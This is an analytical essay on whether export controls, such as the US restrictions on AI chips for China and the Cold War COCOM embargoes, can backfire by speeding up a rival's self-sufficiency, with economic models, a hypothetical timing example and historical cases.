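# When technology restrictions backfire: timing, sequence and rival self-sufficiency

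## What does it mean to restrict a technology too early?

An export control is a rule that forbids sending a product, software or know-how abroad without a government license. Governments have long used such rules to keep important technologies from military rivals. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep China from buying the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and many of the machines that make them. Supporters and critics of the policy agree that China is working hard to build its own chip industry, but they disagree about how much the controls are the reason.

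Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, the American company that leads the world market for AI chips. On December 1, 2026, he made the critics' case to two committees of the House of Representatives. He argued that keeping American suppliers out of China gives the Chinese technology company Huawei a protected home market in which to grow (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*). The internet-policy scholar Mueller argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that cutting Chinese firms off from the best chips only helps Beijing reach the self-sufficiency it already wanted. Self-sufficiency here means being able to meet one's own needs from domestic supply, whatever its quality.

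David Feith, a former technology official on the National Security Council, thinks this gets the cause wrong. Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, points to high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries, electric vehicles, ships, drones and telecom equipment, all industries that China built up or came to dominate without comparable U.S. restrictions. On his account, China was going to build chips too, and selling it American chips would subsidize the effort. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, also opposes selling China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. Both chief executives have a stake in the answer, because Huang sells the chips and Amodei's company competes with the Chinese firms that would use them.

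### Who issues the controls, and what they attach to

The State and Commerce Departments administer most American export controls. Wolf (2019), who ran export administration at Commerce from 2010 to 2017, describes the division in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. State handles military items, while Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses and include AI chips. The department that issues a rule may not have written it. When BIS (2026) announced new limits on remote use of AI chips that November, it credited the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council in its notice.

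Three instruments recur in the history of these controls, and they work on different things.

The Entity List targets buyers by naming foreign organizations to which controlled exports need a license, which BIS often refuses. Because the list names organizations one at a time, a listed company can keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS tried to close that gap in 2025 with a rule covering any foreign firm at least half owned by a listed one. Feith recounts that the administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate.

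American export controls normally apply to American goods. The Foreign Direct Product Rule extends them to certain goods made abroad with American technology, so a factory in Taiwan that uses American machines may need permission from Washington before it ships a chip to a particular Chinese customer. Most countries do not claim such authority over other countries' exports.

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for military exports, also covered commercial satellites from 1999 to 2014. ITAR controls items by type and has no minimum threshold for American content. A European-built satellite still needs an American license for export to China if it contains a single specially designed American part, and Wolf says the government will refuse by default. (The Commerce Department kept the same zero threshold for China when it took over regulation of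 most satellites.) For a foreign manufacturer with Chinese customers, the obvious response is design-out, which means replacing American components with ones from elsewhere.

### From AI models down to machine parts

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Producing the weights takes a great deal of compute, the processing power that specialized chips in data centers supply, and running the model for customers takes additional compute. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and contract manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC make them using machines from a small number of American, Dutch and Japanese firms. Those firms depend on suppliers of mirrors, lasers, valves and other precision components.

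A government that wants to slow a rival's AI can intervene at several points. The October 2022 controls aimed at three, according to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The controls were meant to deny China high-end chips, the design tools and machines for making those chips, and the Western components for building those machines.

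Restrictions at each point take effect on a different schedule. Denying a rival finished chips hurts it this year. Denying it chipmaking machines does little to this year's supply of compute but limits how many chips it can make later, and Feith suggests that this may make machines the most important control of all. Enforcement also differs. CSIS notes that chips are small and easy to conceal, while chipmaking machines are heavy, few in number and hard to install and maintain. A Chinese company can also get compute without importing any chips, by renting time on chips in a Malaysian data center.

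### Three outcomes that "backfire" runs together

When people say that a control backfired, they may mean that the rival became more capable than it would otherwise have been. They may mean that the rival stopped depending on the supplier, which then lost its leverage, the power to hurt a buyer by stopping sales. Or they may mean that firms in third countries took over the supplier's market. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

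In 2026, China seems to be growing more independent in AI chips without becoming more capable. Nvidia held about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to Huang's figure in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press report. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an analyst's estimate that the share had dropped to 55% in 2025. The two figures come from different people and may not measure quite the same thing, but it is hard to doubt that Nvidia's share fell.

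Yet Chinese firms are short of computing power. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as the AI developer DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. After the November 2026 rule on remote access, Tencent said its next generation of models could take longer to develop, and Alibaba said it might scale back its long-term data center plans. Feith cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors the controls, that put Huawei's 2026 output of AI computing capacity at 1% to 2% of American output.

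That independence also extends only to chips. China still imports chipmaking machines in very large volumes, so a Chinese data center can do without Nvidia while the factory that makes its chips depends on Dutch and Japanese equipment.

Capability can also rise while dependence stays the same. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that CSIS rates as roughly equal to the advanced American models of the time. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia hardware. If a shortage of chips pushed the company into efficient methods that it would otherwise have found later or not at all, the controls made a Chinese firm better at AI without making it less reliant on an American supplier. Whether the shortage did this is uncertain, since any developer has reason to make training cheaper.

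The third outcome can occur without any change in the rival. If American toolmakers may not sell to China but their Dutch and Japanese competitors may, the competitors get the orders. China gets the machines it wanted but still has to import them. Wolf regards satellites as the prime example of the general problem. America's allies did not require licenses for most commercial satellite parts, so the American rules gave companies a reason to develop and produce those parts outside the United States.

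People disagree about AI chip controls partly because they are tracking different outcomes. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that his first principle was that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, which is a claim about markets and influence. Feith rejects Nvidia's share of Chinese sales as a yardstick, arguing that chips sold in China train better Chinese models and equip Chinese cloud companies to compete abroad. The controls could be both losing America the Chinese market, as Huang says, and holding Chinese AI back, as Feith says.

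### Too early relative to what?

The complaint that a control came too soon has at least four versions.

- The rival did not yet depend heavily on the supply. A buyer who gets a tenth of its chips from abroad can shrug off a ban, whereas one that has built its data centers and software around a foreign product cannot. This version fits Nvidia badly. If Huang's 95% is right, Chinese dependence on its chips was close to total when the controls arrived.
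- Allies had not joined. Wolf points out that Congress wrote this lesson into the export control law of 2018, which discourages controls that the United States imposes alone. Feith's favorite success is a case where an ally did join: since 2019 Washington has worked with the Netherlands to keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, out of China.
- Related inputs were still open. The 2022 controls stopped shipments of advanced chips to China and left Chinese firms free to rent the same chips elsewhere. By 2026 overseas data centers supplied about 30% of the AI computing power available to those firms, according to an analyst whom Kok and colleagues interviewed. Only in November 2026 did BIS start to require a license for advanced chips in data centers abroad that provide significant compute to companies with headquarters in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS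 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.
- Other sellers existed. This overlaps with the complaint about allies, but the other seller may be a neutral country or one of the rival's own companies, and then no amount of diplomacy will help.

Only the complaint about dependence is straightforwardly an argument for selling longer. A government could in principle secure a missing ally's cooperation through negotiation, or close a loophole with a broader rule, before it announces the control. Where other sellers already exist, waiting will probably bring in more, so the control may be better described as pointless than as premature.

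A seller that restricts a technology too early may also not get the customer back by lifting the control. Washington blocked Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. In December it approved the stronger H200. By then Beijing had begun steering Chinese companies toward domestic chips, and in November 2026 Kok and colleagues reported that Beijing was holding up a shipment of about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong.

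### The comparison that decides it

Whether a control backfired depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a rival would reach parity, meaning a product as good as the one it used to buy, in 2036 if it could import freely, but in 2033 under denial. By that measure, the control backfired by three years. It may still have been worth imposing, because the rival had to use worse products in the meantime, and those years may have been the ones that mattered.

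Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, so much of the argument relies on indirect evidence. The most common evidence is that Chinese chipmaking grew after Washington imposed controls. Mueller mentions the $47 billion that Beijing put into a state chip fund in May 2024, but that was the third such fund. Beijing launched the first in 2014, eight years before the October 2022 controls. Even CSIS, which thinks the controls are pushing China toward self-sufficiency, describes China as intensifying a heavily subsidized effort that already existed.

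The critics' better claim is that controls "accelerated and scaled" Chinese efforts to replace American technology or invent ways around it, as Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch write in the CSIS paper *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*. (Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two American companies that sell chipmaking equipment, funded the paper.) To support this claim, critics would need to show a change in behavior that China's earlier plans cannot explain. The paper offers a possible example: Beijing used to put most of its money into chip manufacturing because it assumed Western technology would stay available, but it turned to funding basic chip research in response to the controls.

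Feith's list of industries is an attempt at the missing comparison, and it shows that China can build a leading industry when nobody has denied it anything. It doesn't show how fast China would have built its chip industry without the controls. Feith also chose successes, so the list omits industries in which Chinese firms could import freely and still stayed behind. His other main evidence is that Nvidia's best chips are, he says, five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, a ratio that could reach 17 by 2027. That is good evidence that Huawei is behind, but it doesn't settle whether the controls backfired. Nvidia could be pulling away for reasons unrelated to the controls, while Huawei is still further along than it would have been in an open market.

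How much the control actually kept from China also matters. Feith cites an estimate that smugglers brought China the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022, through the end of 2025. The middle of that range, about 660,000, would be a third of all the compute in China. If smuggling was this extensive, the control is weaker evidence about the effects of denying China chips than its written terms suggest, whichever side of the debate cites it.

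Calling a control "too early" also requires comparing it with the same control imposed later. Showing that the 2022 rules sped Huawei up does not establish that the same rules would have sped it up less in 2025.

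## How could denial speed up a rival's own industry, and why would timing matter?

Suppose a country imports nearly all of some component, while a few of its own firms make a worse version. Those firms usually struggle to find customers, because buyers who can get the better foreign product generally do, even if their government would rather they bought at home. If the foreign government then bans exports of the component, buyers have to use the domestic version, redesign their products or go without. The domestic makers get orders they could not have won before.

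Those orders bring in knowledge as well as money. A manufacturer finds many of its product's faults only by making it in volume and hearing customers' complaints. A new chip factory typically starts with a low yield, meaning that few of the chips on each silicon wafer work. Engineers raise the yield by tracing one defect after another, but without orders they have few chips to examine.

The best evidence that this happens in China comes from a 2007 rule, fifteen years older than the AI chip controls. It required exporters to get a BIS license for certain dual-use goods if they knew, or should have known, that the goods were headed for military use in China. The draft rule had covered 77 categories, but BIS dropped 18 after public comments and a review. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tracked Chinese firms that had imported any of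 the 59 restricted categories before 2007 and compared them with firms that had imported dropped goods but no restricted ones.

Relative to the comparison firms, the affected firms' imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by about 90%. Their imports of the same goods from the whole world fell by 55%, so other foreign sellers did not make up the loss. Their research spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Chinese suppliers that had already been selling the restricted goods to these firms more than quadrupled their patent applications related to those goods, while their other patenting did not rise significantly.

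This is fairly strong evidence that losing imports makes firms try harder, but much weaker evidence that they succeed, because research budgets and patents don't show whether the Chinese product ever became as good as the American one. A fairly small group of firms probably accounts for most of the quadrupling, since the share of suppliers filing any patent of this kind rose by only 4.4 percentage points. BIS had also decided which goods to drop partly by checking whether China could buy them elsewhere, so the result may not carry over to goods with many other sellers.

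Government subsidies can add to the effect, since a foreign ban is a good argument for them. Liu and colleagues cite Nigmatulina (2021), who found that Russian firms under sanctions after the 2014 annexation of Crimea did better because the Russian government subsidized them. In China after 2007, though, the rise in innovation came mainly from firms that the state did not own. Private firms can get subsidies too, but this looks more like companies solving a supply problem than like a state campaign.

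### Fear of the next cutoff

A firm can start looking for a new supplier just because it sees another firm lose one. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that states that fear a cutoff may act much like states that have suffered one. Their example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international transfers. After the Ukraine crisis of 2014, Western governments threatened to use SWIFT against Russia. President Putin responded that more and more countries were setting up alternative payment systems and looking for ways to depend less on the dollar.

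One Chinese example is ZTE, a telecom equipment company that the United States cut off from American suppliers in 2018. Washington soon reversed the decision, but the episode appears to have led Beijing to broadly reconsider the country's reliance on foreign chips. Chinese firms have since had more reason to worry about losing American suppliers. According to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, the United States added an average of 10 Chinese companies a year to the Entity List from 2014 to 2018, then 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024. Many of the later additions were for evading controls on Russia, but that would probably not reassure a Chinese purchasing manager deciding whether to rely on an American part.

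Whitney and colleagues argue that controls on some American chipmaking tools have pushed Chinese buyers to wean themselves off all such tools, even uncontrolled ones, because they no longer trust American companies to keep delivering. American suppliers' caution gives Chinese buyers another reason to switch. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, found that once the United States restricted sales to a supplier's Chinese customers, the supplier also became less likely to start doing business with other Chinese firms. Suppliers probably worry that an unlisted customer might pass goods on to a listed one and leave them liable.

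A worried buyer can also stockpile, as Chinese chipmakers did with foreign tools, but that only delays the shortage. The longer-lasting response is to help a domestic supplier get good enough to use. Buyers can do either in anticipation of a control, so it can begin to change a rival's behavior before it takes effect.

### What the rival loses

A ban that brings a domestic toolmaker new customers may also cut off its supply of parts. A firm that builds a complicated machine often imports the components that are hardest to make, and it may need years to find or make replacements. This is why the October 2022 controls also covered components.

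Engineers also learn a good deal from a foreign product by taking it apart, measuring it and using it as a benchmark for their own. A ban doesn't remove the machines already in the country, but the newest one available for study gets older every year. The customer also loses the seller's staff, who usually install advanced manufacturing equipment, train workers to use it and fix what breaks, passing on knowledge that isn't in any manual.

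Foreign partners may also help domestic suppliers improve by sharing designs, running joint projects or being demanding customers. The caution that Crosignani and colleagues found among American suppliers therefore gives Chinese firms a reason to find domestic suppliers, but it also deprives those suppliers of some of that help.

In some cases, the losses seem to have been larger than any gains. Liu and colleagues cite work by Egorov and others showing that the export bans after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine hurt Russian firms, and a study that found falling output and income in North Korea after trade sanctions. Neither study looked at innovation, so some Russian firms could have been inventing more while earning less. Takshashila Institution's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026) links a country's resilience to its own capabilities and its alternative partners.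 That seems right, and it would explain why North Korea is a poor guide to China.

A rival may also stop trying to reproduce the product it lost and take a different technical route. Whitney and colleagues call this "designing around", and their main example is advanced packaging, which joins several chips so that they work more like a single, better chip. A firm that takes a different route is held back less by having no foreign machine to copy.

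### Which effect wins

A rival's time to parity is roughly the work remaining divided by its rate of progress, which is its effort multiplied by how productive that effort is. Denial tends to raise effort and lower productivity, so the rival reaches parity sooner if effort rises by a larger factor than productivity falls.

The same ban can speed up one rival and slow down another, depending on how much effort each was already making. For example, a rival might be making 60% of the effort it could make and have 12 years of work left at that pace. If denial raises its effort to 90%, but the loss of parts and training makes that effort 20% less productive, the new pace is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times the old one, and the work takes 10 years. If the rival had already been at 90%, with the same 12 years left, denial could raise its effort only to 100%. With the same loss of productivity, its pace would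 fall to about 0.89 of what it was, and the work would take 13.5 years.

Critics of the chip controls weaken their own case when they stress that Beijing was already set on self-sufficiency, because the more committed it already was, the less the controls could have increased its effort. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* says both that Beijing was already committed and that the controls increased its effort, which is consistent only if China had not already been doing all it could.

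Before the controls, the Chinese government was pushing for self-sufficiency in chips, but the country as a whole was plausibly not trying as hard as it could, because customers who could buy from Nvidia mostly did. Beijing could have pushed those customers toward domestic chips by restricting Nvidia itself, but that would have left its own AI developers with worse hardware. The American ban imposed that disadvantage without Beijing having to choose it.

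### Dependence as power

The formal work on economic coercion is mostly about leverage, and it starts with the economist Albert Hirschman. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), he argued that trade gives a country power in two ways. Through the "supply effect", imports make the country stronger, including in war. Through the "influence effect", the country gains leverage over any partner that would suffer if the trade stopped.

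Hirschman's key assumption is that a country's hold over a trading partner depends on how hard it would be for the partner to replace the trade. A country that wants influence should therefore trade with partners that have few alternatives. To measure this dependence, he built an index of how concentrated a country's trade is among a few partners, and economists still use a version of it to measure market concentration. In an article at interest.co.nz, Barry Eichengreen sees the supply effect today in countries that stockpile rare earths and build up their own semiconductor industries.

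Denial deprives the rival of goods that would strengthen it (Hirschman's supply effect), but the seller also loses the leverage of threatening to stop those sales (his influence effect). Much of the disagreement between Feith and Huang is about which matters more.

Farrell and Newman moved the argument from pairs of countries to networks. They observe that large networks tend to grow lopsided, with a few hubs that nearly everyone has to go through. A state that has legal authority over a hub, and the domestic institutions to use that authority, can spy on what passes through or use the hub as a chokepoint to cut others off. In the chip industry, a chokepoint is a product that few suppliers make and that others cannot quickly replace. Oil is their counterexample because the market has so many sellers that no single point controls it.

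They conclude that chokepoints erode with use. Other states stay in a network only while the benefits outweigh the harm they expect from staying, and each use of the chokepoint increases that expected harm. Their case rests on histories of SWIFT and the internet and has no equations, so they can predict erosion but not how fast it will happen. They also expect the most serious erosion to come from allies. European states control important parts of these networks, or could credibly build their own, and have mostly chosen to go along with Washington.

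Some supporters of governing AI through access to chips share this worry. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for this approach, and lists incentives for decoupling among the things that could undermine it.

### Why a dominant seller might hold back

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, model this mathematically. A dominant country sells a product, such as a payment system, that foreign firms can combine with an alternative from their own country. Both products get better as more firms use them, but the dominant country's product benefits from users all over the world.

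The order of moves matters. Every government first sets taxes and subsidies on its own firms and cannot change them later. The dominant country then makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer: pay or make some other concession, or lose access to the product. Finally, everyone produces. A firm accepts if it would keep at least as much as it would earn without access. The dominant country's power is therefore the gap between what the firm earns with access and without it.

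Suppose a country's firms earn 100 with the dominant country's product and 60 with the home alternative. The dominant country can demand up to 40, and it will demand the full amount if nothing restrains it. The firms then keep 60, so they gain nothing from using the better product. Their use of it also holds back the home alternative, which might earn them 70 if everyone in the country adopted it. Their government therefore does best to shut out the foreign product before anyone makes a threat, which leaves the dominant country with nothing.

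If the dominant country can bind itself to take only 20, the firms keep 80, which is more than 70. The government therefore lets them keep using the foreign product, and the dominant country collects 20. Clayton and colleagues prove more generally that a commitment to take a small enough share leaves both sides better off than no commitment. Complete separation is an extreme result of their simplest model, and the fuller version predicts only a tendency toward separation.

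They suggest that international organizations can serve as such a commitment. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) applies the idea to the institutions that the United States built after the Second World War, which served American interests while limiting what the country could do to its partners.

The model applies only partly to export controls. In the model, the dominant country wants concessions and prefers that the target keep buying. A government that bans chip exports to keep a rival weak wants the denial itself, so a promise to hold back would defeat the purpose. The model also assumes that a country can build a replacement only before it loses access, which rules out most of what people mean when they say a ban backfired. It does support the idea that fear of losing access can lead a country to build its own replacement. This applies best to the buyers Washington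 would like to keep and the products it would like to keep selling them. A government that bans one product therefore has good reason to make a believable promise not to cut off the others.

Clayton and colleagues also find that a seller's power falls quickly as its share of an input shrinks. A seller that controls 95% of an input has much more power than one that controls 85%, because the extra 10% available elsewhere gives a medium-sized country a workable alternative. If the same is roughly true of chips, a seller could lose much of its leverage long before the rival reaches parity.

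*Export Controls and Strategic Adaptation in Global Supply Chains* (Yoon, Oh, Bae, Cheng and Jung, 2026) presents a game model of export controls and is the formal work closest to the backfire claim. According to Ansari's summary in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), controls that are too strict can backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country, while controls that are too lenient allow persistent evasion. In the model, the best controls combine calibrated enforcement with compliance costs that firms can manage.

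That result supports the idea that denial can backfire, but it concerns how strict controls are rather than when they are imposed. A government could also know that a best level of strictness exists without knowing whether its current controls are above or below it.

### A worked example of timing

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. A seller can ban exports of a product now, in five years, in ten years or never. If supply stays open, the rival reaches parity in year 15.

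| Denial begins | Rival reaches parity | Years of denial | Years of leverage lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Year 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 10 | Year 14 | 4 | 1 |
| Year 5 | Year 12 | 7 | 3 |
| Year 0 | Year 10 | 10 | 5 |

"Years of denial" is the time from the start of the ban to parity, during which the rival has to use something worse. "Years of leverage lost" is how many years before year 15 the rival stops needing the seller.

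All three bans backfire in the sense that they bring parity forward, but each still gains more years of denial than it loses in leverage. The late ban has the best ratio, gaining four years of denial for one lost year of leverage. Moving the ban from year 10 to year 5 gains three more years of denial and loses two more years of leverage, and moving it from year 5 to year 0 does the same again. A government that valued both kinds of year equally would act immediately, while one that valued a year of leverage at more than a year and a half of denial would wait until year 10.

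But it also matters when the denial occurs. The ban in year 0 denies the rival the product from year 0 to year 10, and the ban in year 10 denies it from year 10 to year 14. If the two countries go to war in year 12, the rival will have its own full-quality supply under the early ban but will be short of the product under the late one. If the war comes in year 3, only the early ban helps.

The leverage column favors the bans because it assumes that the seller keeps its leverage until parity. A seller that has already stopped its sales can no longer threaten to stop them and can only offer to resume. If leverage instead ends on the first day of the ban, bans in years 0, 5 and 10 lose 15, 10 and 5 years of leverage, which in each case is more than the years of denial gained.

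Waiting also preserves leverage partly because of simple arithmetic. A ban in year 0 has 15 years of remaining work to compress, while a ban in year 10 has only five. If denial always cut the remaining time by a third, bans in years 0, 5 and 10 would lead to parity in years 10, 11.7 and 13.3, so later bans would still bring it forward by less. The pattern in the table therefore reveals little about how rivals behave.

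Waiting works only if the rival doesn't expect the ban. Suppose that in year 0 it becomes convinced that a ban will arrive in year 10, and that this fear raises its effort as much as an actual ban would. It reaches parity by year 10, since it can still import parts and machines in the meantime. The ban then denies the rival nothing, because it no longer needs the product, and the seller has lost at least five years of leverage.

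Finally, suppose the rival was already working as hard as it could. A ban in year 0 adds no effort, and the loss of inputs delays parity from year 15, when it would have come under open supply, to year 17. The seller gets 17 years of denial. If a ban in year 5 slowed the remaining work by the same proportion, parity would come a little after year 16, with about 11 years of denial. Waiting would therefore give the rival five more years of the better product and let it reach parity sooner than a ban in year 0 would.

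A government that cannot tell which kind of rival it faces might consider the two cases equally likely. On average, a ban in year 0 would then deny the rival the technology for 13.5 years and bring parity 1.5 years earlier.

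## Did Cold War controls make the Soviet bloc self-sufficient?

For more than forty years the United States and its allies refused to sell the Soviet bloc a long list of advanced goods. The results differed by product. Soviet mills began making large steel pipe within months of a NATO embargo on it. Factories across the bloc built thousands of computers, but these stayed years behind Western ones until the bloc broke up.

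### How COCOM worked

The allies coordinated their export controls through COCOM, a committee set up in Paris in 1949 and disbanded in 1994. By the end it had seventeen members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), the political scientists Lind and Mastanduno describe it as a gentlemen's agreement. It never became a treaty, which suited governments that did not want to publicize their discrimination against Soviet trade.

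The committee kept three lists, covering munitions, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods. Most arguments were about the industrial list, which often defined a product by its performance, so a company could export a slow computer but not a fast one. Each member had a veto over changes to the lists. A member could ask for an exception to sell a listed item if it could show that the item no longer mattered militarily or that the buyer was unlikely to put it to military use. During the détente of the 1970s, there were thousands of exceptions a year. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, members agreed to stop requesting them for sales to the Soviet Union.

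COCOM also released older technology. *Terms for Soviet access to Western computer technology*, a 1988 essay draft, puts the average restriction on a computer technology at five years. COCOM was therefore partly a system of delay, similar to the later "sliding scale" for China, under which Washington sold technology a fixed number of generations behind the best. But the releases were irregular. In *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, a paper from Stanford's Hoover History Lab, Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) report that the high-technology entries on COCOM's control list were already out of date in 1979 and still badly so a decade later.

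The United States always controlled more than COCOM did, especially where American firms had a near monopoly. Its view of what to control also changed. A Pentagon task force argued in 1976 that the knowledge of how to design and manufacture a product mattered more than the product. The invasion of Afghanistan three years later seemed to support this, because the Soviet army used trucks from a complete factory that Western companies had built for the Soviet Union on the Kama River.

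### Copying IBM

The Soviet Union had good computer engineers in the mid-1960s. The BESM-6, an original design from Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow, ran about a million operations a second. But Soviet institutes and ministries built too many kinds of computer, which could not run one another's programs. IBM had solved this problem in 1964 with the System/360, a family of small and large computers that all ran the same software.

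In 1969, over Lebedev's objections, the Soviet Union and several of its allies agreed to build a family of computers that would run IBM's programs. They called it Ryad, Russian for "row". They wanted the software, which IBM had spent a fortune writing and which they could run for free on compatible machines. The hardware was harder to copy. Engineers could learn from manuals what each IBM System/360 instruction did, but they had to make it work with circuits that their own factories could produce.

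The first Ryad machines appeared around 1972, about seven years after IBM began delivering the System/360. By then IBM was selling its successor, the System/370. The bloc copied that too, and its first versions came out in the late 1970s, again about seven years after IBM's.

Broader estimates of the lag disagree. Lind and Mastanduno cite a former head of the Pentagon's export control effort, who said in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead of 2 to 5 years in electronics. They also cite a later Pentagon calculation that the lead in microelectronics shrank from 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s to 4 to 6 by the mid-1980s. The two figures for the 1970s are hard to reconcile, and the Pentagon was arguing for tighter controls when it made the later calculation. In 1988 a National Research Council committee put the Soviet lag at 5 to 10 years in many computer technologies. Wellman,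 in a book on Soviet computers from about the same time, describes a widening gap with the West. None of these estimates puts the bloc close to parity.

Copying probably helped at first, because it gave the bloc a common standard and a large library of programs. It also made the delay unavoidable, since engineers could not start copying a machine before it existed. Engineers and money went to Ryad, and several Soviet computer lines ended, though Lebedev's institute kept designing its own machines for military and scientific users. Levin and colleagues quote a later study's conclusion that the Soviet Union had "optimized its R&D system for imitation rather than innovation".

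COCOM's export controls can explain why the Soviet bloc needed its own computers, but not why it copied IBM's. The bloc could have built on the Soviet BESM-6, and Soviet officials also considered working with the British company ICL. The bloc became mostly self-sufficient in computers, but its machines were much worse than the ones it could not buy.

Levin and colleagues conclude that Soviet organization was the main problem, because the gap stayed open both when Washington relaxed its controls in 1969 and when it tightened them ten years later. The comparison suggests that free imports would not have closed the gap, but it is not a clean test, because even the relaxed rules kept back the newest machines. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* takes the opposite view, that COCOM essentially worked. The economist Philip Hanson, whose study of Soviet technology imports Lind and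 Mastanduno treat as authoritative, said only that it "probably" did.

### Leaks in place of invention

The Soviet Union also got much of the technology that COCOM meant to keep from it. The KGB created a branch to acquire Western technology in 1963, and by the early 1980s about a thousand of its agents were stealing technology around the world. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that intelligence work, including collection from public sources, had supplied about three quarters of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands.

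Companies also helped the Soviet Union get restricted technology. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state firm, sold Soviet buyers computer-controlled milling machines in breach of COCOM rules. The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard, which used them to make quieter submarine propellers. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests but reconsidered when it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment. The French government later defended the French sale partly by arguing that COCOM did not work very well.

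A leak of this kind defeats a control, but it also removes much of the pressure that could make denial backfire. Once the Soviet navy had the milling machines it needed for quiet propellers, it had less reason to wait for Soviet toolmakers to build an equivalent. The purchase also taught those toolmakers little. Levin and colleagues note that Soviet agents and buyers mostly obtained finished products, often without the knowledge needed to make and maintain them.

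Legal imports could also create dependence. Hanson found that importing Western chemical plants left Soviet industry dependent on importing more of them. In one case, Soviet managers made British exporters rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified using both hands and making three counterclockwise turns.

The Soviet record in microelectronics is weaker evidence about the effects of denial than COCOM's rules would suggest, because for much of the period Soviet industry was responding to a mixture of denial, theft and permitted sales. The Pentagon attributed the shrinking American lead to Soviet acquisitions from the West. If it was right, the lead shrank because enforcement failed, not because Soviet industry developed its own technology after being denied the West's.

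### The pipe embargo

Oil discoveries between the Volga and the Urals had made the Soviet Union a major exporter by the late 1950s. It planned a huge pipeline system but could not make all the wide pipe it needed. TIME's *The Allies* reported that the country had turned to Western manufacturers, mostly West German and Italian, for 40% of the required 2.5 million tons.

*What's in a pipe?* recounts that NATO officials feared Moscow would use the oil as a weapon, and in 1961 the American delegation proposed an embargo. COCOM was the obvious body to impose one, but Britain objected, and a single objection was enough to block it. In November 1962 NATO's council instead asked members to stop the sales, but the request was not binding.

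West Germany complied with the embargo, and Chancellor Adenauer's government canceled a Soviet order worth $20 million. TIME reported that rebels in parliament had gathered enough votes to restore the order, but Adenauer's party walked out and denied them a quorum. Britain did not apply the embargo. Italy kept delivering under existing contracts, and Japan and Sweden, which were outside NATO, also sold pipe.

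In the spring of 1963, a plant at Chelyabinsk in the Urals produced its first 40-inch pipe. A shortage of pipe still delayed completion of the Druzhba pipeline, which carried oil to Eastern Europe, from 1963 to September 1964. NATO dropped its pipe embargo in 1966. By 1969, work had begun on a second Druzhba line, using 48-inch pipe.

Of the Cold War controls, this one came closest to backfiring. The West delayed one important pipeline by about a year, and the Soviet Union became able to make a product it had been buying from West Germany.

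But the embargo was probably only partly responsible. Nobody builds a pipe mill from nothing in a few months, so some of the work at Chelyabinsk must have been under way before November 1962. The embargo may well have sped it up, but it is hard to say by how much.

The gain also didn't last. Soviet industry had caught up with the pipe of 1962, but it fell behind again as pipelines got wider, this time without an embargo. In 1970 the Soviet Union agreed to buy 1.2 million tons of 56-inch pipe from West Germany and to sell it gas in return.

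### The Siberian pipeline sanctions

The next dispute was over a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. Gas loses pressure as it travels, so a long pipeline needs compressors along the route, driven by large turbines. British, West German and Italian firms had contracts to supply about 125 turbines designed by General Electric, and the key rotating parts came from the United States.

After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, the Reagan administration stopped American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 it extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American firms and to foreign companies that used American technology under license. European governments had wanted the Soviet gas pipeline and had not agreed to either measure. *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (Wallerstein and Snyder 1991) describes how Britain and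 France used "blocking statutes" to stop companies on their territory from obeying Washington. European governments told their firms to carry out the contracts, and in November 1982 Reagan lifted the sanctions. The European turbines went to the Soviet Union, and the pipeline was carrying gas to France by early 1984.

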